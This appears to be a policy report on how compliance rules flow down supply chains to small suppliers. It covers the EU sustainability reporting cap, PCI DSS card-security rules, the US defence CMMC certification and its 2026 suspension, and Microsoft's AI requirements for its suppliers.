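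Scope 3 has 15 categories, including purchased materials, transport and the use of the firm's products. If the supplier buys 500 tonnes of steel a year and making each tonne emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the steel alone adds 1,000 tonnes. To replace this estimate with a real figure, the supplier would have to ask its steel merchant, who might have to ask the mill. The cap spares the supplier this work, but in this example the emissions it leaves out are more than eleven times as large as those it covers.

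If the supplier declines, the customer can use an estimate, which meets its legal duty to report on that part of its value chain. The customer's auditor must respect the refusal. A supplier with eight employees could refuse to give even the Scope 1 and 2 figures.

### Requests the cap does not cover

The cap applies only to information that a company collects for its CSRD report. The legislators exempted requests for any other purpose, including risk management. A company that has promised to reduce its suppliers' emissions can still require Scope 3 figures by contract to track its progress.

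A supplier may find it hard to tell why a customer wants information. A purchasing department might send a questionnaire to help it choose suppliers, while a colleague copies the same answers into the sustainability report. The directive has no specific rule for requests that serve both purposes. A customer that wants to keep its old questionnaire could describe it as risk management, and a 60-person supplier is unlikely to challenge that in court.

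Requests for legally required due diligence are also exempt from the limit. Under a separate EU law, very large companies must look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and act on what they find. The Omnibus I Directive restricts this duty to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. Small suppliers have the most to lose from displeasing customers of this size.

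Banks, too, can ask for more when they assess a loan. The European Commission encourages banks and insurers to keep their requests within the voluntary standard as far as possible, but does not require them to. Gisby reports that some banks' systems flag a small firm as a higher risk if it ignores sustainability, so a firm that refuses every question may find it harder to borrow.

The cap therefore mainly affects requests that the law itself created, and has much less effect on the voluntary frameworks that large companies were already imposing on their suppliers. The multinationals questioned Turn in 2022, before the CSRD took effect. If they sent the same questions in 2027 to decide whether to keep buying from Turn, the cap would not stop them.

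### Whether suppliers will refuse

Even where the cap applies, a supplier may prefer to answer, because the provisions that give it the right to decline do not oblige the customer to keep buying from it.

Suppose the extra answers would cost a supplier €2,000 a year to produce and the contract earns it €100,000. On financial grounds alone, the supplier should refuse only if doing so raises the chance of losing the contract by less than two percentage points. For a contract that earns €20,000, the threshold is ten points. The right to refuse is therefore worth least to suppliers when they deal with their most important customers. Gisby also expects commercial pressure on suppliers to continue, although he predicts that they will receive fewer requests overall.

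His prediction could still be right even if hardly any supplier refuses. Before the reform, a company might have sent a long questionnaire because it feared that its report would otherwise be incomplete. Now a company can meet its legal duty to report on smaller suppliers without collecting anything from them beyond the cap, and its auditor can't object, so it has less reason to ask the extra questions. This may help small suppliers more than the right to decline, because they benefit without having to confront a customer.

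The notice may have a similar effect, since a purchasing manager who has to mark 40 out of 60 questions as optional may decide to delete them. But a supplier may also read a polite note about its legal rights and conclude that a good supplier would answer anyway.

Lawyers' advice could reduce requests further than the law demands. Linklaters told its clients that they cannot request additional information from suppliers below the threshold, and advised them to remove such questions. This advice is stricter than the directive. The European Commission's *Feedback on sustainability reporting standards* (2026), a Q&A on the cap, explains that companies may still ask for more as long as they don't require it.

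The effect of the cap itself will be hard to isolate. Many companies will stop reporting under the CSRD from 2027, so they will no longer need to collect data for it. Those that continue will need less information, because the July 2026 changes cut the mandatory data points in their own reports by more than 60%, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* by PANA, Poland's audit regulator. If small suppliers receive half as many questions in 2028, the cap, the fall in the number of reporting companies and the shorter reports could all be responsible. Comparing firms just below and just above 1,000 employees might help to separate these effects, but it would reveal little about a firm with 60 employees.

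### The benefit of one format

The strongest practical argument for the cap is that many customers may come to accept the same answers. Respondents to EFRAG's consultation supported using the original voluntary standard to replace the separate questionnaires from banks and large companies.

The saving depends on how many customers a supplier has. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer's questionnaire takes 25 hours to answer, while a report under the voluntary standard takes 40 hours to prepare, plus two hours for each customer who receives it.

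| Customers asking | Separate questionnaires | One report, accepted by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 hours | 42 hours |
| 3 | 75 hours | 46 hours |
| 6 | 150 hours | 52 hours |

A supplier with six such customers would save 98 hours. If two of the six also insisted on their own questionnaires, for purposes that the cap doesn't cover, the supplier would spend 102 hours and save only 48. A supplier with a single customer would do better to answer that customer's questions directly, which it may do because the standard is voluntary. The benefit therefore depends mostly on whether customers accept the common report for all their purposes, which the law can't require.

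A common format could also improve the answers by reducing the fatigue that Fraser and colleagues described. But customers will still receive self-attested figures from small firms, because the standard does not require anyone to check them. The Commission left out an audit to keep costs down.

### What customers will no longer learn

The cap prevents customers from requiring some information about serious harm for their CSRD reports. The voluntary standard covers pollution that firms already have to disclose to the authorities, fines for bribery, and sites in or near protected natural areas, but all of these fall outside the cap. They are excluded because they don't apply to every firm, which also makes them informative about the firms they do apply to. A customer can look up some of this in public records, but it would first have to suspect that there was something to find.

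The same problem arises with accidents. The cap includes the number and rate of accidents at work, and the standard counts any accident that causes a death or more than three days' absence. The separate figure for deaths is outside the cap, so a customer can find out that a supplier had two accidents last year but can't insist on knowing whether anyone died in them.

On human rights, a customer may require a supplier to say whether it has a code of conduct or a human rights policy, but not whether the document covers child labour or forced labour. A supplier can meet that requirement with a template from the internet. The supplier must also say whether there have been confirmed incidents of child labour, forced labour or discrimination among its own workers. This is more useful, but a firm with no system for investigating complaints may have no confirmed incidents to report.

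Gisby says many investors are unhappy because large companies' Scope 3 figures are likely to become less accurate and less common. Companies can estimate missing figures, but the estimates usually rely on industry averages. If the bracket maker in the earlier example switched to recycled steel and cut the emissions from its steel from 1,000 tonnes to 250, a customer using an average would still record 1,000, and the supplier would get no credit for the change unless it volunteered the new figure.

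Suppliers with low emissions have more reason to report them, and this can distort the customer's total. Suppose one supplier emits 400 tonnes and another emits 1,600, while the industry average is 1,000. If only the cleaner one reports its figure and the customer uses the average for the other, the customer will record 1,400 tonnes instead of the true 2,000, which is 30% too low. It could lower its reported emissions further by persuading more clean suppliers to answer. Using the average for both suppliers would give the right total.

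Supporters of the cap can reply that much of the lost information was of little use. In the study of Chinese listed companies, suppliers under more climate pressure from their customers disclosed more but did not emit less. If answering more questions doesn't change how a small firm operates, it takes up the firm's time without benefiting anyone. Gisby's own advice to small firms is to start with the one or two issues that matter most to their business, which is easier for an owner who isn't filling in several questionnaires.

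This reply is weaker where customers act on the information they receive. Schiller found that American suppliers' toxic emissions fell after their foreign customers became subject to new environmental rules, and those customers probably needed some information from the suppliers to put pressure on them. A customer that cares about its suppliers' conduct can still get this information by asking for it during purchasing or due diligence. Customers that only wanted to complete a report are the most likely to stop asking, and their suppliers probably had the least to gain from answering.

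The Commission must review the voluntary standard at least every four years and, by 30 April 2029, publish an assessment of how many firms use it. To find out whether the cap has reduced the burden on small firms, researchers would also need to count the questionnaires those firms still receive and ask what each one was for.

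## Payment-card and defence security rules for small merchants and subcontractors

If a shop takes card payments, its bank can require it to confirm every year that it protects customers' card details. This requirement comes from a contract that the shop had little say in, and nothing like the EU's cap limits the questions it must answer.

The payment-card rules come from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private standard that the card companies wrote. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), Visa developed the first version, released in December 2004, and the other card companies aligned their own programmes with it. Two years later, the companies formed the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. The standard has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card data in transmission, limiting access to staff who need it, and regularly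 testing systems for weaknesses. A few American states, including Nevada, have since written the standard into law, but most merchants follow it because a contract requires it.

### From the card company to the corner shop

A card company such as Visa usually deals with a merchant's bank and has no contract with the merchant itself. The bank, called the acquirer, processes the merchant's card payments. The card company holds the bank responsible for its merchants' compliance with the security rules, so the bank requires compliance in each merchant's contract. Merchants must also make sure that any firm handling card data for them complies. Large companies may also ask their suppliers for proof of compliance, as Microsoft's supplier programme does.

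The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but does not enforce it, as its chief technology officer explains in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018). If a merchant doesn't comply, the card company can fine the merchant's bank, whose contract usually lets it recover the money from the merchant. After a theft of card data, the merchant may also have to pay for a forensic investigation, replacement cards and some of the fraud. The bank can stop processing the merchant's payments, which few shops would survive.

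Small merchants often face a much milder penalty in practice. Many payment processors add a monthly fee, typically tens of dollars, until the merchant files its paperwork. At $30 a month, an owner could decide to pay $360 a year rather than spend several days working on security.

Card companies sort merchants by the number of transactions they process. Visa's levels are roughly as follows:

| Level | Visa transactions a year | Usual proof of compliance |
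|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Yearly report by an outside assessor or a qualified internal one |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in total | Questionnaire, if the bank requires it |

A café that takes 200 Visa payments a day has 73,000 transactions a year and belongs in Level 4. It has to follow the same standard as a supermarket chain, wherever the requirements apply to its systems, but it can usually attest to its own compliance.

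### Compliance between assessments

A firm can improve its security shortly before the yearly assessment and neglect it afterwards. The American telecoms company Verizon, whose consultants assess firms against the standard, checks for this several months before the final assessment. A firm passes this interim check only if every control that applies to it is in place.

In 2014, about 20% of firms passed an interim assessment of their compliance with the payment-card security standard, PCI DSS, according to Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015). The share rose to 48.4% in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016 (Verizon, 2017), then fell for three years in a row, to 27.9% in 2019, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020). Fewer than half of the firms kept all their controls in place over the life of version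 3.2.1 of the standard, from 2019 to 2024.

These are the best figures available, but they describe large firms. For the 2015 report, Verizon's assessors examined large multinationals in more than 30 countries, according to Violino (2015). Changes in the mix of clients could explain some of the swings from year to year. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so it benefits if firms worry about these results. The figures exclude small merchants that only fill in a questionnaire. These merchants have fewer systems than a multinational but rarely employ anyone to look after them, so their compliance could be better or worse.

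The pass mark is also very strict, because a firm must have every applicable control in place. Suppose 250 controls apply, and each has a 99.5% chance of being in place, independently of the others. The chance that all 250 are in place is 0.995^250, or about 29%. If each control were 99.9% reliable, the firm would pass 78% of the time. A low pass rate can therefore occur even when firms keep most controls in place most of the time, though lapses may not be independent, since one bad manager can let several controls lapse together.

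Firms had the most trouble sustaining the requirement to test their systems and networks regularly. A firm can install a firewall once, but it has to keep repeating its tests. Verizon describes many firms' approach to the old version as "fire and forget". A firm that does the work for the assessor and then lets it lapse falls somewhere between substantive and symbolic implementation. Passing the yearly assessment proves only that the firm could show compliance at that moment, for the sites and devices sampled, as Verizon acknowledged in a report that Digital Transactions quotes.

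### Whether compliance prevents breaches

Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low* describes how Verizon also investigates thefts of card data and has compared these cases with its assessments since its early reports. By 2017, none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. The breached organisations also showed lower compliance with 10 of the 12 main requirements.

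The first result is weaker than it sounds. In 2019, 72% of the firms that Verizon assessed weren't fully compliant either, though presumably most had not recently had customers' card numbers stolen. Investigators who arrive after a theft also know that something went wrong, so they have good reason to keep looking until they find a missing control.

Comparing firms on each requirement is more informative because it doesn't depend on such a strict pass mark. But the breached firms came to Verizon after a theft and the others came for an assessment, so the two groups may have differed in many ways. A careless company, for example, may skip the required controls and also make mistakes that the standard doesn't cover. A better test would record firms' compliance first and then count how many suffered thefts over the next few years. It is reasonable to think the controls help, but Verizon's figures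 can't show by how much.

### Letting a specialist handle the cards

A small shop can avoid most of these duties by never handling card numbers. An online shop can send customers to a payment provider's page or embed the provider's form in its own checkout. A high-street shop can use a terminal that encrypts the number before it reaches the till, so the shop learns only that the payment went through.

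A merchant that outsources its handling of card data can usually fill in a shorter questionnaire. The shortest one, for online and mail-order merchants that outsource all of it, has about 30 requirements, compared with more than 200 for a merchant that stores card numbers itself. If each control is 99.5% reliable, the chance that all of them are in place is 86% with 30 controls and 29% with 250, even if the owner is equally careful in both cases.

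The customer's safety now depends mostly on the provider, which has security staff and, if it is large, a yearly visit from an outside assessor. This seems more efficient than teaching every small merchant to run an encrypted database. But a flaw at one provider can expose all of its merchants at once. Tomei and colleagues raised the same concern about shared AI components.

Outsourcing doesn't remove every risk at the shop's end either. Web pages often run scripts (small programs) from other companies, and attackers tamper with these to copy card details as customers type them. Version 4.0 of the standard, released in 2022, requires merchants to list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages. In 2025 the council dropped this requirement from the shortest questionnaire and instead asked merchants to confirm that their site isn't susceptible to such attacks. A merchant that embeds a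 payment form can get its provider to confirm that the form is protected when installed as instructed. Small shops may well find this easier, but they then rely on the provider for the remaining check too.

### Self-attestation in American defence contracts

Security rules for American defence contractors also spread from firm to firm through contracts, but they are a government requirement rather than a voluntary framework. The customer at the top of the supply chain is the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and federal regulations supply the contract terms.

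About 200,000 companies work for the US defence department, and roughly three quarters of them are small, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Since 2016, companies that hold basic contract information have had to meet 15 security requirements. Those with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, have had to meet 110. This information might include a technical drawing of an aircraft part.

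Contractors accepted these duties when they signed their contracts, and a flow-down clause required them to impose the same duties on subcontractors that handled the same information. The department mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its Inspector General reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. Some did not use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and some did not enforce strong passwords.

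The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified after complaints from industry. The programme mainly checks whether firms meet the security requirements already in their contracts.

| CMMC level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
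| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself or, if the information is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Firms pay the outside assessors who judge them, which could create the same conflict of interest seen in factory audits.

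The card companies ask for less proof from merchants with fewer transactions, but the department sets its levels by how sensitive the information is. A machine shop with 12 employees and one sensitive drawing can therefore face the same 110 requirements as a manufacturer of fighter jets. This makes sense because a thief gets fewer card numbers from a small café than from a supermarket chain, but a stolen drawing is just as useful to a foreign military whichever company lost it.

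Outsourcing also helps the machine shop less than it helps the café, because somebody at the shop has to open the drawing to make the part, while the café never needs to see a card number. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026), written by an advisory firm that sells CMMC services, suggests building a separate secure system for the sensitive information and keeping the rest of the business outside it, which can make the task much smaller.

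### What certification costs a small firm

The department estimated that a single assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The federal Small Business Administration's estimate for third-party certification was much higher, at up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimated combined cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion.

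The higher estimate for a single firm probably includes the cost of putting the security measures in place. The department can argue that this isn't a cost of certification, because contractors had already agreed to take those measures. Part of a half-million-dollar certification bill may therefore be for work the firm had already promised to do. A firm that had met all 110 requirements would need to pay only for the assessment and its preparation.

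Some of the cost may fall on firms that never needed to comply. Officials mark sensitive information inconsistently, so a contractor may not know which files the rules cover. According to *News Updates 2026* (2026) from Secureframe, which sells compliance software, several industry groups say that the department and its main contractors therefore impose blanket requirements on subcontractors, including some that won't handle any sensitive information. A contractor that is unsure whom to include can protect itself by including everyone, so a requirement can spread too far, whereas in the earlier supply-chain example one got lost on its way to the third tier.

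### The suspension of outside assessments

The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase II was due to add outside assessments to new contracts from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July.

Department of War officials said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department also said, in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), that there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations before the November deadline. Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were only around 100 assessors in May, when experts thought the programme needed thousands. GAO had warned in March that the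 department had no documented plan for such a shortage. The department could have issued waivers, but too many would have undermined the checks the programme was meant to provide.

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that contracting officers now have instructions to remove requirements for outside assessments from requests for bids, and from existing contracts when they next extend or amend them. The security requirements and Phase I self-assessments still apply to contractors and subcontractors, and the government can still inspect selected firms.

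The department asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to remarks by the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Davies argued that an assessment shows a firm's security at one moment, while threats keep changing, and that CMMC left out the machines on manufacturers' production lines. Verizon's interim results support the first point, because many large firms let their payment controls lapse between yearly assessments. But this is a reason for more frequent checks, which self-assessment alone doesn't provide.

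In late October, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The outside audits were still on hold in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon. The firm says the department bypassed the public rulemaking process, according to *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026).

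### Honest firms can leave too

The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the CMMC assessors, told the department that contractors' self-attestation had failed. It has an interest in outside assessments, but the 2019 audit supports its claim, since it found that many contractors were not meeting requirements they had agreed to.

Self-attestation is stricter now than it was then. To post a Level 2 self-assessment, a firm must mark each requirement as met or not met, and the department's system calculates the score. According to BDO, the firm can't submit the assessment if it scores below 88 out of 110 or leaves any of the more heavily weighted requirements unmet. Prosecutors can also check the record. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a firm that knowingly misrepresents its security, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share.

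A large penalty can partly make up for rare inspections. In the supplier's-choice model, the supplier with the $100,000 margin complies if its chance of being caught is at least 0.35. If it also had to pay $250,000 when caught, that threshold would fall to 0.10. But the penalty works only on owners who know about it and understand the 110 requirements well enough to tell whether they meet them. An honest owner who misreads a requirement will report a good score and leave the firm's systems insecure.

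An outside assessor can catch both dishonest and mistaken attestations, but every firm has to pay for the assessment, including those whose attestations were accurate. Suppose a machine shop earns $80,000 a year on defence work before compliance costs, and good security costs it $50,000 a year. If it attests honestly, it clears $30,000. An assessment at the top of the department's cost range, spread over three years, adds about $39,000 a year and leaves the shop with an annual loss of $9,000. The shop gives up defence work, and so does a competitor that signed the same statement without doing any of the security work, so the department loses a secure supplier as well as an insecure one.

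It is hard to tell how many firms have left. The department's announcement cites Small Business Administration data but gives no number, and most firms did not yet need an outside assessment. Some may have left in anticipation of one, and others because of the security requirements themselves. The suspension gives that second group little reason to return, since the 110 requirements still apply. If the government paid for the assessment instead, the honest machine shop could stay, and the department would still find out about its competitor.

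Card rules cover far more small firms than defence rules do, but small merchants have less reason to stop taking cards than subcontractors have to leave defence work. A café that stopped taking cards would lose customers, and it can pay a provider to take over most of its security duties. A machine shop can't hand over its defence drawings in the same way, but it may be able to switch to civilian work, such as making tractor parts.

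The suspension may change little for subcontractors that stay in defence work. BDO expects large contractors to keep asking suppliers for evidence of security, and says an existing certificate may still matter to those contractors. A small firm could therefore still need an outside assessment to win work, even though the government has stopped requiring one.

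## AI requirements that large buyers put on their suppliers

Large companies also require outside assessments of their suppliers where no government rule requires it. Microsoft does this through its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance (SSPA) programme. According to its web page, *SSPA*, the programme covers suppliers worldwide that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems in their work for the company. In September 2024, Microsoft added AI requirements to the programme's existing ones on privacy and security.

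### How a supplier gets a green status

Suppose a firm with 12 employees sells an online tool that uses AI to transcribe recorded phone calls, and a customer-support team at Microsoft wants to buy it. The firm first fills in a profile stating what data it will handle and where, whether it uses subcontractors, and whether it provides an AI system. A supplier that doesn't seek approval for AI work can avoid the AI requirements, but Microsoft's teams then can't hire it for that work.

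According to Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), a supplier's profile determines which requirements the supplier must meet. A representative of the supplier responds to each requirement and signs a self-attestation. The supplier must repeat this every year, within 90 days of receiving Microsoft's request, and the programme's staff can't grant extensions.

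A supplier's status is green once it has completed its tasks and turns red if it misses the deadline. Microsoft's purchasing tools check the status and block new purchase orders to red suppliers for work that the programme covers. A new supplier can't start work until its status is green. The manager who wants the transcription tool therefore can't overlook a missing form. Many small merchants can pay a monthly fee instead of filing their payment-card paperwork, but Microsoft's guide doesn't give suppliers that option.

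Microsoft is almost certain to notice a missing form, but it may not notice a false answer. Its staff review any answer in which a supplier says that a requirement doesn't apply or conflicts with a law or contract. They may also ask for evidence of compliance, but the guide doesn't commit them to checking every claim. This means a careless supplier that ticks "compliant" may hear nothing more, while an honest one that marks a requirement as irrelevant has to explain why. In the supplier's-choice model, the chance of getting caught (d) could therefore still be low for suppliers that comply only on paper.

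For riskier work, Microsoft also wants outside assurance. The transcription firm would need it on several counts:

| What the firm does | Assurance that Microsoft accepts |
|---|---|
| Handles personal data in its own online software | An assessment against Microsoft's requirements, or ISO 27001 (security) together with ISO 27701 (privacy) |
| Sells software as a service | An ISO 27001 certificate for that software, if the contract requires one |
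| Provides an AI system | An assessment against the AI requirements, or ISO 42001 |

A firm with 12 employees could end up with three ISO certificates.

### Who checks the supplier's answers

The supplier chooses the assessor and pays for the assessment. Microsoft's *SSPA Preferred Assessors List* (2024) names firms that the company's purchasing department has vetted, but suppliers can use others. Vetting gives Microsoft some control over quality, but the assessor still depends on the supplier for its fee, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Assessors also compete for suppliers' business. The consultancy SC&H, which describes itself as a preferred assessor, advertises compliance "in 60 days or less" below Sefchick's explanation of the rules, *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (2026).

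The assessor writes a letter confirming that the supplier complies. Microsoft doesn't accept a letter that lists unsolved problems, which gives the supplier a strong reason to fix them first. But it also means that Microsoft can't tell from the letter whether a supplier passed at once or had to correct ten failures the week before.

The letter may also cover less than a buyer would expect. Under the template in Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Sample Report* (2024), the assessor examines the "design" of the supplier's controls, with "and operating effectiveness" in brackets, apparently as an option. An assessor could judge the design by reading the firm's plan for handling AI failures and deciding whether it would work. Judging operating effectiveness would also require finding out whether staff followed the plan when something failed, so an assessment of design alone can't distinguish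 substantive from symbolic implementation.

### The AI requirements of October 2024

Microsoft's AI requirements form Section K of its data protection requirements. In the version dated October 2024, the section had 18 items (Microsoft, 2024).

A supplier had to name a person or group responsible for its AI system and write an incident plan. The plan had to cover how the supplier would tell Microsoft about a failure, and how long it would take to switch off a feature or roll back the whole system. The supplier also had to assess risks such as bias and security weaknesses, log failures and misuse, and keep monitoring the system. If the system proved unfit for an intended use, the supplier had to tell its customers and either fix the problem or stop offering the system for that use.

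Section K also required red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. For the transcription tool, the testers might check whether a caller could trick it into revealing another caller's details. The supplier had to fix any vulnerabilities before deployment. Section K didn't specify how many testers to use, how long they should work or what they should try. A small firm could plausibly have met the requirement by asking two engineers to attack the tool for an afternoon.

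Suppliers also had to report their systems' rates of false alarms and misses separately. Suppose the transcription tool also flags callers who want to cancel their subscription, and 200 out of 10,000 callers do. The tool misses 10% of these callers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,800. It would flag 180 callers correctly and 196 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Its overall accuracy would still be almost 98%, so a buyer who saw only that figure could not tell how unreliable the flags were.

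Microsoft lets the supplier define which error rates are acceptable rather than setting a maximum, much as firms that use ISO 14001 set their own environmental targets. The support team has to read the supplier's disclosure to check whether the rates meet its needs.

Another item required suppliers to identify groups of people who might get worse results. If the transcription tool gets 4% of words wrong for 90% of speakers and 14% wrong for the other 10%, who have unusual accents, its average error rate is 5%. A buyer who sees only that average wouldn't know that the tool works worse for people with those accents.

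For nearly every item, Microsoft wanted a document as evidence, which puts small firms with good habits but little paperwork at a disadvantage.

### What changed in March 2026

In 2025, Microsoft required outside assurance from some AI suppliers, but only from publishers, the firms that own or control an AI system. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) generally allowed suppliers that only used another company's AI to leave AI out of their profile. Version 12 of the programme, from March 2026, extended the requirement to deployers, which install, run or maintain AI systems for Microsoft, its customers or the public. A consultancy that adds another company's chatbot to a Microsoft support page now needs an assessment or a certificate.

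The rule is less clear for a translation agency whose staff use a chatbot to write first drafts. The guide defines deployers mainly as those who make an AI system available for others to use. But Sefchick describes deployers as firms that use third-party AI to deliver their services, which would include the agency.

Microsoft loosened other rules at the same time. In 2025, a supplier whose AI could seriously affect people's lives, for example in credit scoring or medical diagnosis, needed an ISO 42001 certificate. A supplier that had its AI practices assessed against Section K had to use a preferred assessor. Version 12 dropped both rules, so although more suppliers now need outside assurance, they have more choice in how to get it.

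Microsoft also removed three AI requirements, including the one on red teaming, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026). Schellman sells these assessments, but Microsoft's own texts support its account. Section K of Microsoft's Japanese version of the requirements (2026) has 13 items, none of which requires red teaming, and the Chinese (2026) and Korean (2026) versions have the same 13.

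| Subject | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person or group | Required | Required |
| Incident plan | Required | Required |
| Red teaming before deployment | Required | No longer required |
| Responsible-AI programme | Separate requirement | No separate requirement, but the supplier still needs a document describing its programme |
| Risk assessment | Required | Required |
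| Error rates and known limits | Required | Required |
| Groups that may get worse results | Supplier must identify and disclose them | No longer required, but the risk assessment must consider bias |
| Monitoring | Required | Required |
| Prohibited AI practices | Not mentioned | Banned in work for Microsoft |

Schellman describes most of the changes as consolidation. That is fair for the responsible-AI programme, which is now covered by the evidence that suppliers must hold, but not for red teaming, which no other item covers. The Japanese version still defines red teaming in its list of terms, although none of the requirements uses the term.

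Suppliers must document their defences against well-known attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), but they can meet this requirement with defences that nobody has tested.

One argument for dropping the requirement is that many deployers can't repair the models they install, so they would have struggled to meet a duty to fix every vulnerability. A red team's findings can also go out of date when the model's developer releases a new version. Sefchick interprets the change as a move from a single test to accountability over the system's whole life. However, red teaming, unlike monitoring, can find faults before people use the system. Microsoft could have kept the requirement for publishers, which can change their own systems.

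Microsoft's requirements don't define the prohibited practices. Their wording resembles the EU's AI Act, which bans certain kinds of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). If Microsoft means the same practices, it now forbids some work that it would have allowed in 2025 with an ISO 42001 certificate. Its 2025 guide listed "social credit-scoring" among the sensitive uses that required the certificate.

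Microsoft's guide contains no figures on how many suppliers turn red, how many AI failures they report or how many stopped doing AI work after the rules changed. The documents therefore show what Microsoft demands, but not whether its suppliers' AI systems have become safer.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an article from the Estonian standards body EVS. Like the older ISO standards for quality and the environment, it concerns how a firm organises its work. An auditor checks, for example, whether the firm has a policy on AI, makes somebody responsible for it, assesses the risks and monitors its systems.

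Microsoft accepts the certificate in place of an assessment against Section K because it considers the two closely matched. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024) compared them item by item and found counterparts in the standard for 17 of the 18 requirements, all except red teaming. In 2024, a supplier with the certificate still had to attest that it did red teaming, but the ISO auditor didn't necessarily check. Microsoft later removed the requirement, which closed this gap. It may have intended that, though its requirements give no reason for the change.

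An ISO certificate can also save a supplier money because the supplier can show it to any customer, while the assessor's letter covers only the supplier's work for Microsoft. As with the EU's voluntary reporting standard, the saving depends on how many customers accept the certificate.

It is unclear how many firms hold an ISO 42001 certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly count, gives totals for 16 standards, including about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO 27001, but not for ISO 42001. Certification is also new. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says it was the first major cloud provider to announce an accredited certificate, in November 2024. Eight months later, ISO (2025) published its specific rules for the bodies that certify firms against the standard.

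A buyer needs to check what the certificate covers. AWS's certificate covered four named services when it was announced, so customers using other AWS services could not rely on it. One of the four, Amazon Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate covers how AWS manages the service and doesn't show that each of those models is safe.

Two certified firms could sell chatbots that differ greatly in safety. Testers might get dangerous advice from one chatbot in 1% of attempts and from the other in 30%, even if both firms had assessed this risk, documented it and put somebody in charge of it. The auditor checks that process but has no minimum safety score that the chatbot itself must meet.

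A supplier's process can still matter for safety. A firm that can switch off a faulty feature within minutes may cause less harm than one with a slightly better model but no plan. AI systems also change so often that a firm's process may indicate how safe next year's version will be better than a test of this year's version does. But the process helps only if staff keep following it after the audit, and many firms with older ISO certificates did not do so consistently.

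### AI questions from other buyers

It is hard to tell how many other large buyers ask small suppliers about AI. Microsoft publishes its requirements, but questionnaires that purchasing departments email to suppliers usually stay private. CDP can count the suppliers that receive its climate questionnaire because all the buyers use the same system, but there is no such shared record of questions that buyers send separately.

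Accounts from firms that sell assessments are a poor substitute for data on what large buyers demand of their suppliers. Schellman's and SC&H's descriptions of Microsoft's main changes match Microsoft's own texts, but they don't show what other buyers demand. Both firms also gain if suppliers believe that every customer will soon want an assessment.

Large AI providers expect some customers to ask for assurance about their AI services. AWS tells customers that its ISO 42001 certificate gives them further assurance, and Microsoft announced that it had obtained the same certification for its Copilot assistant. But a customer that wants assurance from AWS may not ask a 12-person supplier for anything similar.

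Microsoft's rules require some suppliers to set terms for the AI firms and subcontractors they work with. Version 12 requires a supplier that works with another AI firm to have a signed agreement covering data handling, confidentiality, intellectual property, liability and incident response. A flow-down clause also requires the supplier to bind any subcontractor that handles Microsoft's data to terms that protect Microsoft at least as well as the supplier's own contract does. The transcription firm could impose such terms on a freelancer who corrects its transcripts, but if it rents its AI model from a large developer, it will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

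Long AI questionnaires would be irrelevant to many suppliers. EVS reports that 20% of businesses in the EU used AI in 2025. If a buyer's suppliers were typical, about 80% would have no AI use to report. A buyer can spare those suppliers most of the work by first asking whether they use AI, as Microsoft does in its supplier profile. The EU's value-chain cap offers suppliers little protection against AI questionnaires, because it covers only information that customers collect for their sustainability reports.

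### Whether AI developers bind their own vendors

AI developers also buy from suppliers. They may pay outside firms to label training data, test models or provide sales and payroll software, and these vendors may see personal data or details of unreleased products.

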